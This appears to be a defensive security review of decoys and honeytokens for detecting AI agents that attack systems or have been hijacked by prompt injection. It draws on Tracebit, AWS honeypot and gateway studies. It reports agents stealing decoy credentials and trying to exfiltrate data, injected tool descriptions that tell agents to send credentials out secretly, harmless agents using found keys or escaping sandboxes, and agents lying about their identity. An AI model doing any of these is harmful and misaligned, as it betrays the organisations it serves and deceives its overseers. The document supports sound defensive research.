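Tracebit's later *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows that decoys do little to stop an agent if nobody responds. It covers 773 runs with seven models and mainly tests Context Bombs, which are traps meant to slow or divert an agent. In the 71 baseline runs, which had Tracebit's standard decoys but no Context Bombs, agents reached at least one objective 70 times. In 41 of those runs, they did so within five minutes.

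A graphic at the end of Tracebit's report labels the baseline runs "without deception" and lists them as producing no alert. That contradicts the report's description of the method and makes Context Bombs look better by comparison. The baseline runs did include decoys, but nothing acted on their alarms. With no security team in the test to cancel the agent's access, the decoys could only have reduced the number of successful attacks by deterring the agents.

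The 8-minute lead may also be shorter in practice. If it is counted from when the agent touches the decoy, some of it passes before anyone knows, because CloudTrail takes a few minutes to deliver its logs. A person then has to read the alert and decide what to do. In *Context bombs*, Tracebit co-founder Cox (2026) called the earlier results reassuring but also sobering.

### When an agent suspects a decoy

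Some agents recognise decoys, and Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive. Tracebit expects recognition to become more common because an AI agent can check a suspicious item against far more of its surroundings than a person would have time to.

Suspicion can also work against the attacker. According to Brucato, telling a model that there might be deception can greatly reduce the number of full compromises. An agent that can't tell decoy keys from real ones can avoid all the decoys only by leaving the real keys alone too. Honeywords, which are believable false passwords, made every guess risky for the same reason. An attacker who warns their agent about decoys might therefore trigger fewer alarms but also steal less. The agent would escape this trade-off if it could reliably pick out the decoys, which again depends on how well they fit their surroundings.

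Recognising a trap also doesn't help an agent much if it fails to act on what it noticed. The security company NebuSec tested ARTEX, an open-source program that runs several AI workers at once to attack a target. *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*, on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that the workers picked up planted material in 33 of 36 runs: all 18 with a DeepSeek model and 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6. In some cases one worker recorded a warning about a planted file and another opened it anyway, because ARTEX doesn't pass warnings between workers in real time.

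NebuSec's bait was files designed to run code on the attacker's machine, so its count doesn't measure how often agents use decoy credentials. The count does suggest that attacking agents are rather careless with what they find, and these agents' models were larger than Ghifiardi's. NebuSec sells security services and chose the bait with ARTEX's weaknesses in mind, which probably raised the figure.

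### An agent on an AWS decoy server

In all these laboratory tests, researchers chose the model and gave it its goal. Decoys on the open internet can show what intruders' agents do when no researcher is directing them. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define agent honeypots as decoy systems built to attract autonomous attackers. They argue that defenders know almost nothing about how attackers' agents behave in real attacks, and recommend that organisations already running honeypots start recording what these agents do.

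AWS has a large network of this kind, called MadPot, with tens of thousands of fake servers that imitate commonly attacked software. On 3 December 2026, AWS described what happened on one that posed as an MCP server and offered tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. The fullest account is in the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). A visitor requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, correctly called the one that gave out credentials. It tested these decoy credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection to the machine.

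The visitor then set up scheduled tasks so it could return, listed the storage buckets and user accounts, and asked for a key to Bedrock. It tried five ways to send the fake data out, switching whenever one failed. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. A CloudTrail alarm that took five minutes to arrive would have come more than a third of the way through.

AWS has "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It argues that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. According to AWS, a fixed script could have matched the visitor's speed but couldn't have called tools it wasn't written to use. Clubic (2026) adds that the tools had no public documentation.

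There is strong evidence that the visitor was not a person. AWS engineer Eric Brandwine told AFP that 348 milliseconds is faster than any human can read, as reported in Boursorama's *Cyberattaques : les IA des entreprises, nouvelle cible privilégiée des pirates, selon AWS*. The evidence that it was not a script is weaker, because an MCP server lists each tool's arguments in a standard format, and an ordinary program could search for a tool with "credentials" in its name and fill in its arguments. 348 milliseconds is also quick for a large language model, which has to read the list and write the call. The pauses between actions are better evidence of a model. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, but the longest gaps, 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed its strategy. That pattern fits a model that plans for a while and then runs a batch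 of commands.

This is one striking case, and it can't show how often attackers' agents use the decoys they find. AWS picked it from a network that records almost two billion interactions a day, and the published accounts give no count of agents that looked at a decoy server and left. The server also had nothing real on it, so every credential the visitor could find was a decoy, as in the last condition of Study 2.

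### What internet-facing decoys can measure

Decoys on the internet are a good way to measure how often attackers attempt attacks and how soon they start. AWS counted about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. The median time before anyone contacted a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Boursorama points out that these are counts of attempts, not damage. Most of the attempts may also come from ordinary scanning programs, which were searching the internet for weak servers long before AI agents existed.

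OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a smaller honeypot experiment, which ran from May to July 2026 on an MCP server that anyone could use without logging in. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 of them communicated in MCP's format, and only 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 looked up stored secrets 248 times, and someone later used three credentials stolen from the server against a live AWS account. The summary doesn't identify the visitors as AI agents.

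The operator has to tell agents apart from scripts and people before counting them. Timing is one clue, as in the AWS case. Ghifiardi mentions an earlier honeypot by Reworr and Volkov that combined timing with hidden instructions in its replies, since a script would ignore them but a language model might follow them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to remain difficult to identify because they can vary their behaviour and write new code during an attack.

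A decoy that poses as an AI service can gather much more. Each request an agent sends to its model includes the instructions, the results so far and any notes, so an agent that uses a decoy as its model sends all of this to whoever runs the decoy. This happened to agents running on ARTEX. CJ Moses reports on AWS's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot captured requests containing the agents' operating memory. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents were stealing keys for AI services, checking that each one worked and adding it to a shared pool that paid for further searches.

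This is direct evidence about credential use, and it favours decoys, because an agent that tests every key it steals will also test a decoy. But the memory contains the agents' own record of their work, which could be wrong, and Amazon cautions that the agents hadn't necessarily breached every target on their lists.

Symantec ran a similar decoy and obtained another agent's complete instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the instructions listed about 74 tools, including some for collecting credentials, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec's decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the instructions show what the operator wanted but not whether the agent could do it or how it would have treated a decoy key.

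These decoys are on fake servers, where a visitor can only take the decoy or leave. They can't show what an agent would do inside a company that also has real credentials, where it could take something real instead, as the agent in Study 1 did.

### What carries over to manipulated agents

Placement should matter just as much when an attacker manipulates an organisation's own agent, since an agent that finds a real key first may not look further. If the accounts assistant can read a folder containing three real administrator keys, removing them does more to prevent theft than adding a decoy. The company can then leave a decoy as the only key in the folder.

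The rates at which attacking agents used decoys may not apply to a manipulated agent. Ghifiardi's agents had the records as their goal from the first instruction. A manipulated agent begins with an ordinary task and meets the attacker's text partway through, while the company's instructions are still in its context. It also runs on a model the company chose, whereas an intruder can choose one that rarely refuses, including what Tracebit calls "abliterated" models, whose refusals have been deliberately removed. The accounts assistant might therefore decline to try a key that an intruder's agent would test at once.

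Tracebit's agents are the closest to a manipulated agent in one respect, because they started with a valid identity and limited permissions. But they had to search for something beyond those permissions, which led them to the decoys. The finance agent in Microsoft's invoice attack didn't need to search, so Tracebit's detection rate doesn't apply to an attack like that.

A company's own agent, hijacked by text hidden in an invoice, may also differ from an intruder in how well it recognizes decoys. The person who hid the text usually can't see the company's storage, so they can't tell the agent which keys to avoid. But the agent may know more than an intruder would. If the accounts assistant can search a wiki that lists the decoys, it might read the list and avoid them, so the list should be kept where the company's agents can't reach it.

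Internet-facing decoys can also reveal attempts to manipulate agents before any agent is exposed to them. In August 2026, an intruder tried to add false tool descriptions to one of AWS's decoy MCP servers. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that connected, such as to send its credentials to an outside server, and told it not to show the message to the user. No agent loaded the descriptions, and AWS thinks the intruder was only testing the method. The descriptions closely resemble the attack Microsoft described. A company could use captured text like this to test its own agents.

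None of this evidence includes a false-alarm rate for decoys inside a company. AWS can treat anyone who takes credentials from an unadvertised fake server as hostile, but in one of Ghifiardi's later runs, a harmless agent used the decoy even though it had the correct key.

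## How often do harmless agents set off a decoy?

Harmless AI agents may set off decoys more often than people do. *Honeypots for AI Agents* puts the false-alarm rate for a fake host "near zero", and *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* also argues that nothing legitimate should trigger an alert. This is mostly right for people. A bookkeeper who finds an administrator key in a stray file probably doesn't know how to log in with it, and could lose their job for trying. An AI agent usually does know how, and may conclude within seconds that the key would help with its task.

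A harmless agent here means an organisation's own agent that no attacker has manipulated. It may still make mistakes or go beyond its task.

### Why agents touch what people leave alone

Agents search more widely than people do. A clerk looking for a supplier's old contract opens the two or three folders where contracts usually are. The accounts assistant may search all of cloud storage and open every match, because it can't tell whether a file is relevant without reading it. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes agents on developers' machines that read credential files this way while gathering background for a task. Such an agent may then decide that a key it came across is relevant to the job and use it.

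Agents also tend to follow directions they come across. Thinkst sells a decoy called Agent Provocateur, a web server that greets visiting agents in ordinary language, offers to help and asks them questions. In Thinkst's internal tests, attacking agents fell for decoys of this kind every time, which Thinkst attributes to agents being highly "suggestible". It reports no tests on harmless agents, but they are probably suggestible too. A company's own agent that found the server while looking for a printer might answer its questions.

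The third habit is looking for more keys when a task goes wrong. Brandwine, the AWS engineer, told Computertrends that when defenders give their own agents an impossible task, the agents get more and more entangled and then start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of their sandboxes and looking for more keys. This is one engineer's observation, without any counts. If it is typical, false alarms will be concentrated in sessions where something is broken, for example because a password has expired or a disk is full, and AgentShield's test on routine tasks would have missed most of them.

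### A harmless agent that already had the right key

In the last of his four studies, Ghifiardi saw a harmless agent use a decoy. On 14 November 2026, he ran four "engagements", each with several attacking agents and one harmless agent on the same made-up records service. As in his second study, an agent that used the decoy key from the debugging page lost its access. Each agent had its own signed identity, so cutting off one didn't affect the rest.

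In engagement B, all six agents ran on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The harmless agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, chose the key it found there over its own, and lost its access. In total, the gateway cut off five agents, one of them harmless.

Ghifiardi doesn't explain why the agent made this choice. A small model may have given more weight to a key it had just read than to one in its original instructions. Engagement D hints that a larger model might do better, since the harmless agent there ran on the 9.7-billion-parameter model and saw the decoy key but didn't use it. However, that agent also never managed to export any records, so it wasn't very capable.

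The other two engagements are less informative. In engagement C the harmless agent ran out of time, and in engagement A a fixed script with no model behind it completed the work without trouble. That leaves two harmless AI agents that saw the decoy, one of which used it. Two agents are too few to calculate a useful rate, and Ghifiardi didn't test the system with realistic harmless traffic. Engagement B does show that giving an agent a working key isn't always enough to keep it away from a decoy. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as "high-signal but not conclusive", and prefers responses that the company can reverse.

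### What an alarm means when manipulation is rare

Even a small false-alarm rate can be a problem, because manipulated sessions are probably much rarer than harmless ones. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions and an attacker manipulates 1,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000. If 90 per cent of the manipulated agents use the decoy, they set off 900 alarms. If 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions also uses the decoy, those sessions set off about 10,000 more. Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 alarms, or about 8 per cent, then come from manipulated agents.

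Bayes' rule gives the same answer in general form. Write M for a manipulated session, H for a harmless one and A for an alarm. The chance that an alarm means manipulation is

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | H) × P(H)]

Here P(A | M) is the share of manipulated sessions that raise an alarm, and P(M) is the share of all sessions that are manipulated. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.001), or about 0.08. The result depends heavily on how often harmless agents use the decoy.

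| Harmless sessions that use the decoy (invented) | Alarms from manipulated agents | Alarms from harmless agents | Chance that an alarm means manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

Even if the decoy caught every manipulated agent, the figure in the first row would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent, because harmless agents would still set off ten times as many alarms as manipulated ones.

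The share of sessions that attackers manipulate has a much larger effect, so the same decoy can be reliable on one agent and raise mostly false alarms on another. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers is a more likely target than one that formats internal reports. If attackers manipulated 1 session in 100, about 90 per cent of alerts from even the decoy in the first row would be correct.

An alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time may still be worth having. It raises the chance that a session was manipulated more than 800-fold, from 0.01 per cent to about 8 per cent. A company with 1,000 sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm about every eleven days, which a security team could handle. But if each alarm automatically cut the agent off, about eleven harmless agents would lose their access for every manipulated one.

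The published tests can't show which row is realistic. If a test of n independent sessions produces no false alarms, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the last row would therefore take about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar's decoy search raised no alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, which is consistent with all three rows.

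### False alarm or overreach?

The example counts every alarm from a harmless agent as false, which is right if the company only wants to know whether an attacker has manipulated an agent. But a company may also want to know when its own agents exceed their scope, and Anthropic designed its December study around such agents. By that standard, an alarm is correct when an agent uses an administrator key nobody gave it, even if no attacker is involved.

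Ghifiardi classes Engagement B as a false positive because the agent was doing legitimate work for a legitimate user. But the agent used a key it had found on a debugging page even though it had its own, and many companies would want to know about that. It seems more useful to count this as a false alarm only for manipulation, since the alert correctly flagged overreach.

A harmless agent can set off a decoy while doing what the user asked. It might answer an ordinary question about logs with Beelzebub's decoy log tool because it confused the decoy with the real tool. Or it might open a decoy file because the file's name matched a search the user asked for. The company can fix the first problem by changing the decoy's description and the second by moving the file.

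In the invented figures, suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 harmless alarms in the first row are cases of overreach and the other 4,000 are simple mistakes. Then the company would want to know about 6,900 of the 10,900 alarms, or 63 per cent, although the chance that an alarm indicates manipulation is still 8 per cent. A vendor could honestly advertise either figure as its accuracy, so a buyer should ask which kinds of alarm the vendor counts as correct.

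Telling manipulation from overreach takes some work. If the agent was manipulated, its recent input should contain text that sent it towards the credential, while overreach is more likely to follow a series of failed attempts at the task. Asking the agent is less reliable. When Thinkst's decoy server asked one attacking agent for a fingerprint identifying its machine, the agent made one up.

### Waiting for use

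The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to trigger an alarm only when an agent uses the decoy, not when it reads it. In Ghifiardi's engagements, an alarm on reading would have flagged both of the harmless agents that saw the decoy key, while the alarm on use flagged one.

A web decoy can similarly send an alert only when it is used. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* describes a fake administrator login page that sends an alert only when someone submits the form, and suggests that a fake API should do so only when a request contains the expected fields. An indexing program that only fetches the login page therefore doesn't trigger an alert.

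If the company raises an alert only when someone tries to log in with a decoy, it misses agents that read the decoy and do something else with it, such as e-mailing it to an attacker. It also misses intruders who look at the login page and move on. The company can still log each reading of a decoy without raising an alert, and check the log when something else looks wrong.

### Telling agents the rules

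A company can also tell its agents which credentials they may use. It might instruct the accounts assistant to use only the access supplied for the task, and to stop and report if that access isn't enough. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's Siren evaluation, recent Claude models on routine tasks often reached beyond their permitted area in scenarios built to tempt them, but did so far less often once the instructions stated the rules. The results don't reflect real-world risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, which also reports that two models completed about 9 per cent fewer tasks with Anthropic's full set of safeguards.

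A clear rule in the agent's instructions against using found keys also makes the remaining alarms easier to interpret. An agent that uses one despite the rule has overstepped, but without the rule it may have had reason to think it was allowed to.

The rule also reduces coverage, because some manipulated agents follow it too. One might refuse to try the decoy key but still follow the attacker's other instructions, such as forwarding invoices with its normal mail tool. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rule cuts harmless use of the decoy from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000, and cuts use by manipulated agents from 90 to 45 per cent. The chance that an alarm comes from a manipulated agent rises from 8 to about 47 per cent, but the decoy now misses 55 per cent of manipulated agents instead of 10. Some of those missed agents will have done no harm because they obeyed the rule,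 but operators can't tell how many from the alarm log.

The rule should name the permitted credentials and not the decoys, since a manipulated agent would read it too.

### Moving decoys off the normal route

*Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends putting decoys where attackers expect to find something valuable but legitimate users rarely look. For the accounts assistant, a folder of old IT handover notes is better than the folder where it files invoices. The company can check an agent's logs from the past few months and avoid any folder, tool or route that the agent has used for real work.

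A decoy placed off the normal route may also be off the attacker's route, like the decoys that the agent in Ghifiardi's first study ignored. Ghifiardi got his best detection rate by moving the decoy to the debugging page, but the harmless agent in engagement B found it there too.

A company can partly avoid this trade-off by placing decoys where attackers have a reason to look and harmless agents don't. An agent processing invoices doesn't need the history of a code repository, but an attacker hunting for credentials may well search it. The trade-off is harder to avoid when a decoy is meant to catch overreach. An agent that has run out of storage will look for a solution close to its work, so the decoy has to be nearby, where harmless agents may also find it.

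### A trial period

A company can run decoys for a few weeks with logging only before it lets them trigger any automatic response. Staff trace each contact to the task that caused it, then move the decoy, rename it or exempt the program responsible. This should quickly remove the most frequent false alarms, because many of them will come from the same scheduled job doing the same thing every night. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that the places harmless agents try to access also show where the company needs tighter access limits.

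During the trial, a manipulated agent that uses a decoy keeps its access until somebody reads the log. If an attacker has already manipulated an agent, staff may also mistake its behaviour for normal and exempt it. Any exemption leaves a gap that lasts after the trial ends, so it is safer to exempt one task's contact with one decoy than to exempt the whole agent.

A short trial can reveal common problems but can't prove that the remaining rate of false alarms is low. After 10,000 harmless sessions without an alarm, the rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3 in 10,000. With the other invented figures unchanged, as few as 23 per cent of alarms might then come from manipulated agents. Ten thousand runs of the same nightly job give even less assurance, because they mostly repeat one observation. Earlier results also become less useful when the model changes. The two harmless agents in Ghifiardi's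 engagements ran on different models and treated the decoy differently.

After these adjustments there should be fewer alarms, but the company can't assume there are fewer attacks. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an intruder who can spend resources to check whether a key is a decoy before using it. A defender who values detection wants as many decoys as possible among the keys, up to the point where the intruder is only just willing to try one. But an intruder who is that unsure gains the most from checking. When checking takes a moderate amount of resources, the defender may have to reduce the share of decoys among the keys the intruder would use, so that checking isn't worthwhile. If checking then comes to require fewer resources, intruders can trigger fewer decoys while using just as many real keys.

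Gans's result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions on the cost of checking and how the defender groups the keys. It also concerns intruders who weigh their chances, not harmless agents. Still, it gives a reason not to judge a set of decoys by how few alerts they now raise. The company can test the decoys directly by running its own agents on copies of real tasks, some with injected instructions and some without, and counting how many agents in each group use a decoy.

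## What can be done once a decoy has been used?

When the accounts assistant tries the decoy key, the company should confirm that the alert is authentic, identify the agent and session, suspend the agent's access, save the record, find out what the agent read, and replace any real credentials it saw, roughly in that order. Suspension comes early because the later steps can take hours, and a manipulated agent could do more damage in the meantime.

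### Confirming the alert

If an alert can suspend an agent, intruders have a reason to forge one. If a gateway acted on every message like "the accounts assistant used a decoy" without checking that it was real, an intruder could shut down the company's agents one by one. Ghifiardi built safeguards against forged alerts into his gateway and tested them in his third study.

The alerts there come from OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program that imitates a network service and reports anyone who tries to log in. A small adapter program accepts reports only from OpenCanary's network address, removes sensitive details such as the password the visitor typed, and signs the rest with HMAC. This method calculates a short code from the message and a secret that only the adapter and the gateway hold. The gateway recalculates the code, and a mismatch means somebody forged or altered the alert.

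A signature doesn't stop an intruder from recording a genuine alert and resending it later. The gateway therefore rejects any alert that is more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received, so it only has to keep a record of each alert for 30 seconds.

A company that uses decoy AWS keys should count the 30-second limit from when its own program signs the alert. CloudTrail usually takes minutes to deliver its log, so a limit counted from the attempted login would reject nearly every alert.

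The gateway also needs to identify each client in a way that other clients can't fake. Web requests often include a header with the sender's original address, but a client can write anything there. A suspended agent could use the header to continue under another name, or to try a decoy under a harmless agent's name and get that agent suspended. Ghifiardi's gateway ignores the header and identifies each client by its network connection or, in his fourth study, by a signed identity.

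### From the alert to a refused request

For Study 3, Ghifiardi ran the gateway and OpenCanary on Google Cloud with an attacking client and a legitimate one. He gave the attacker a valid token so that only the alert could end its access. The attacking client then logged in to OpenCanary. The gateway recorded the suspension 13 milliseconds after OpenCanary recorded the login, and refused the attacker's next request for the records 76 milliseconds later. The refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. The legitimate client then completed all 100 of its requests.

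All 14 checks in the study passed, including tests with a forged alert, a replayed alert and an attempt by the suspended client to pose as another client. However, a script ran the checks in a fixed order, and no AI agent took part. The 303 milliseconds is a single measurement (an earlier version of the gateway took 266). The study shows that suspension can be almost immediate when the decoy reports directly to the gateway.

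In Study 4, where AI agents did take part, most of the delay was the time the agents took to use the decoy key after receiving it. In engagement D, the gateway suspended three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the debugging page gave out the key. It suspended each agent the first time that agent used the key, so an alarm triggered by reading the key could have come most of a minute sooner. The gateway then refused 58 more requests from the three agents, including new attempts to use the decoy minutes later. The other agents kept their access.

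These agents ran on a small model on Ghifiardi's own computer, and faster agents would leave less time between reading a decoy and using it. The visitor to AWS's decoy server tested the credentials there within ten seconds. The delay is dangerous mainly when the agent has also seen a real key, because it might try that key first.

Ghifiardi lists several reasons why his gateway isn't ready for production. It keeps its list of suspended clients in memory, so a restart would presumably let them back in. If several agents share a network address and the gateway identifies clients by address, suspending one would suspend them all. Response software also needs protecting. Ghifiardi found that an attacker could have used his dashboard for monitoring the agents to reach other internal machines. He fixed the flaw, which didn't affect the gateway.

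### Suspend, review or pause?

A company can suspend the agent automatically until someone restores it, have a person review the alert before deciding whether to suspend the agent, or pause the agent automatically while a person reviews the alert.

| Response | Harm from delay | Harm from error |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Very little after the alert arrives | A harmless agent may be out of action for hours |
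| Human review first | The agent keeps its access until someone decides | Very little, since few harmless agents lose access |
| Reversible pause | Very little, if the review ends before the pause does | A short interruption for a harmless agent |

The argument against waiting for a person to respond is that AI agents can attack quickly. Tracebit reports that an agent takes roughly 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise Tracebit's simulated company when there are no decoys or other deception. Zeltser, in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, cites a 2025 warning from the analyst firm Gartner that detection and response will no longer be enough against attackers who use AI. Gartner wants countermeasures that act independently of humans. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Snehal Antani, head of Horizon3, a security company that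 sells decoys, claims that they can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", provided that the company using them also builds the processes to react and contain the attack.

The case for review is that harmless agents also set off decoys. Suppose p is the chance that an alarm is real, D is the harm from waiting for a reviewer if it is real, and E is the harm from stopping a harmless agent. Acting at once is better when

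p × D > (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p > E / (D + E)

In an invented example, a manipulated accounts assistant would do $10,000 of damage before a reviewer could stop it. Suspending a harmless assistant until the next morning would cost $2,000 in late payments, and pausing it for 15 minutes would cost $50. Automatic suspension until morning makes sense only if at least about 17 per cent of alarms are real, because 2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) is about 0.17. By the same calculation, a 15-minute pause makes sense if more than about 0.5 per cent are real. If 8 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, the pause is justified but the longer suspension is not.

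The calculation assumes that a reviewer decides within 15 minutes. Ghifiardi's gateway restores access after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has looked, so an attacking agent can wait out the suspension. A later version of the gateway extends the suspension if another alert arrives, but an agent that has learned to avoid the decoy won't trigger one. For an agent that can send money or confidential files, it would be safer to continue the suspension until a person ends it, and to page a second person if the first doesn't answer.

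A pause can also be partial. The gateway could block the accounts assistant's outgoing e-mails and payments but let it keep reading invoices, which would disrupt less work if the alarm is false. An inference hook could stop the model itself, though this might leave an invoice half processed.

Any automatic response gives outsiders a way to stop the agent. Someone who wants to disrupt the company could send an invoice with hidden text telling the assistant to try the decoy key. If the assistant obeys, the gateway shuts it down, and the next such invoice triggers another shutdown. The company could set aside the document the assistant read before the alarm, so that the assistant doesn't read it again when it restarts.

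### Keeping the record

The gateway's log contains the agent's requests, but other evidence, such as the full prompt, the agent's notes and any scripts it wrote, may exist only in the agent's container. The company should copy this evidence before deleting the container.

It should also be able to tell if anyone has altered the log. Ghifiardi uses a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes, and in a hash chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

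hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ joined to entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and hₙ is the fingerprint for entry n. If an intruder edits the third entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Ghifiardi acknowledges that someone who can replace the entire log can also recalculate every fingerprint. A company can guard against this by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a system that its agents can't reach.

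The saved record will contain the attacker's text, and perhaps real passwords that the agent read. If the company has another AI agent summarise the incident, that agent will read the hidden instructions too. A person, or an agent with no tools that could do harm, should handle the record.

### Finding and replacing exposed credentials

The search for exposed credentials should begin with the document that changed the agent's behaviour (the invoice, in the accounts example), which may have come long before the alarm. Investigators list every real password or key in the files, messages and tool results the agent received afterwards. They should treat each one as stolen even if the log shows no attempt to use it, because the agent may have encoded it and sent it out in an ordinary-looking e-mail.

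Sometimes the first sign is an attempt to log in with the decoy key from an unknown machine outside the company, so the company initially has no session to suspend. If it planted that key in only one folder, it can check the storage log to see who opened the file and trace what they did next.

To replace a credential, the company has to cancel it at the service that accepts it. Removing it from the file isn't enough, because a deleted token can still work, as happened in the Perplexity case. Normally the company issues a new key, moves its programs over to it and then cancels the old one. If someone is already misusing the old key, the company may have to cancel it first and accept that some programs will stop working.

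Much less needs replacing if the agent never sees reusable credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a product called Corvic Security Vault, which adds credentials to an agent's requests much as a gateway does. The agent's code never held a reusable credential, and no credentials reached unrelated addresses. The experiments covered one configuration in the authors' own account. The paper lists authorising individual actions as a remaining risk, so investigators would still have to check what a manipulated agent did through the vault.

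Before restarting the assistant, the company should remove the invoice and check the agent's saved memory for injected text.

### Decoys that stop an attacking agent

Some decoys are meant to hinder an attacking agent, which gives the defender more time. Tracebit's first Context Bombs were decoys containing short texts on subjects that a model or the company serving it is likely to refuse. An agent that reads the text often stops working, and the decoy still raises its alarm.

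In July 2026, Cox published a test of five models across 152 scored runs. The agents attacked Tracebit's simulated company, with instructions to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Some runs had no decoys, and the others had one decoy secret containing the added text.

| Outcome | Runs without a decoy | Runs with the added text |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |
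| Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the text and in none with it. Kimi K2.6, the least affected, still completed an attack path in 22 per cent of runs with the text, down from 80 per cent. In the runs that had a decoy, no agent completed an attack path without setting off an alarm.

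The test had no group with an ordinary decoy and no added text, so it can't by itself separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. But ordinary decoys alone stopped almost no agents in Tracebit's October tests, so the text probably accounts for most of the drop.

Each model had only about 15 runs per condition, if Tracebit divided them evenly. When none of 15 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, by the rule of thumb used for false alarms. Tracebit also tried many texts in a smaller simulation, discarded most and published those that still worked in the full test. This selection favours good results, and the texts may do worse against newer models.

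### Decoys that waste an agent's time

By October, Tracebit was using the name Context Bomb for a wider range of traps. Its *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* tested nine techniques on seven models, first separately and then together. One gives the agent encrypted material to crack. Another is an effectively endless decoy service. In one run, a GLM model recognised this after the service had produced 825 pages from the same six fragments. A third is meant to get the agent to reveal what access it has and what it intends to do.

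With all nine techniques in place, GPT-6 Astra took nearly nine times as long on each run and completed fewer than half as many objectives. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91 per cent and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold.

In these figures, "up to" refers to the best result, and Townsend's 91 per cent is unrelated to the 91 per cent in the July table. The cost per objective includes spending on runs that achieved nothing, so it rises when agents spend more or reach fewer objectives. If spending rose fivefold and objectives fell by four fifths, the cost per objective would rise 25-fold. Astra's extra time includes work on decoys after it had already reached an objective, so the defender doesn't gain nine times as long to respond.

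Tracebit planted a false security report that labelled real targets as decoys, which worked against some models but not others. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving exploitable weaknesses untouched. Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it, possibly because the list of supposed decoys gave it places to look.

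The false report could also mislead the company's own agents and staff. If the accounts assistant or an agent that helps the security team came across the report, that agent might tell staff that a real database was a decoy.

### Agents without guardrails

The texts added in July work only if the attacker's model refuses something. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that they work only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without guardrails locally. Help Net Security also points out that Tracebit hadn't measured how models with their refusals removed would react. If a stored secret makes the model stop, an attacker could also have the agent's software skip that secret and start again.

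The objection is weaker against the time-wasting techniques, since a model without guardrails can still spend an hour on a useless file. It doesn't apply to the alarm, which goes off when an agent reads the decoy, whatever the model does next. Cox accepts that attackers will adapt, and that a company would still have to investigate and contain an agent that had stopped.

A company's own agents present almost the reverse difficulty, because they normally do have guardrails. Text that stops the company's model would stop a harmless accounts assistant as well as a manipulated one. Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects other developers' models. This avoids interrupting the company's agents, but it also lets a manipulated one continue. A pause at the gateway works on either kind of agent, whatever model it uses.

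### Identifying the model behind an attack

Once a decoy has caught an attacking agent, defenders may want to identify its software, for example to choose a suitable Context Bomb or to link several attacks. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make a visitor supply revealing information before they release the fake credentials it wants.

One of these decoys is an MCP server that asks for the name of the model the visitor uses, as if this were a normal part of connecting. Agents often give a false name first, usually that of a retired model, so the researchers keep a list of common false names and accept the first valid name that isn't on it. This method identified the model correctly in 84 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the decoy.

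If an agent gives no usable name, its writing may still identify it. The server requires the agent to write a few short work records, and the researchers count short sequences of letters in them, giving more weight to the rarer ones. This turns the writing into a list of numbers, f. They have made a similar list, Tₘ, for each known model m from earlier attacks, and they choose the model with the highest value of

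cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

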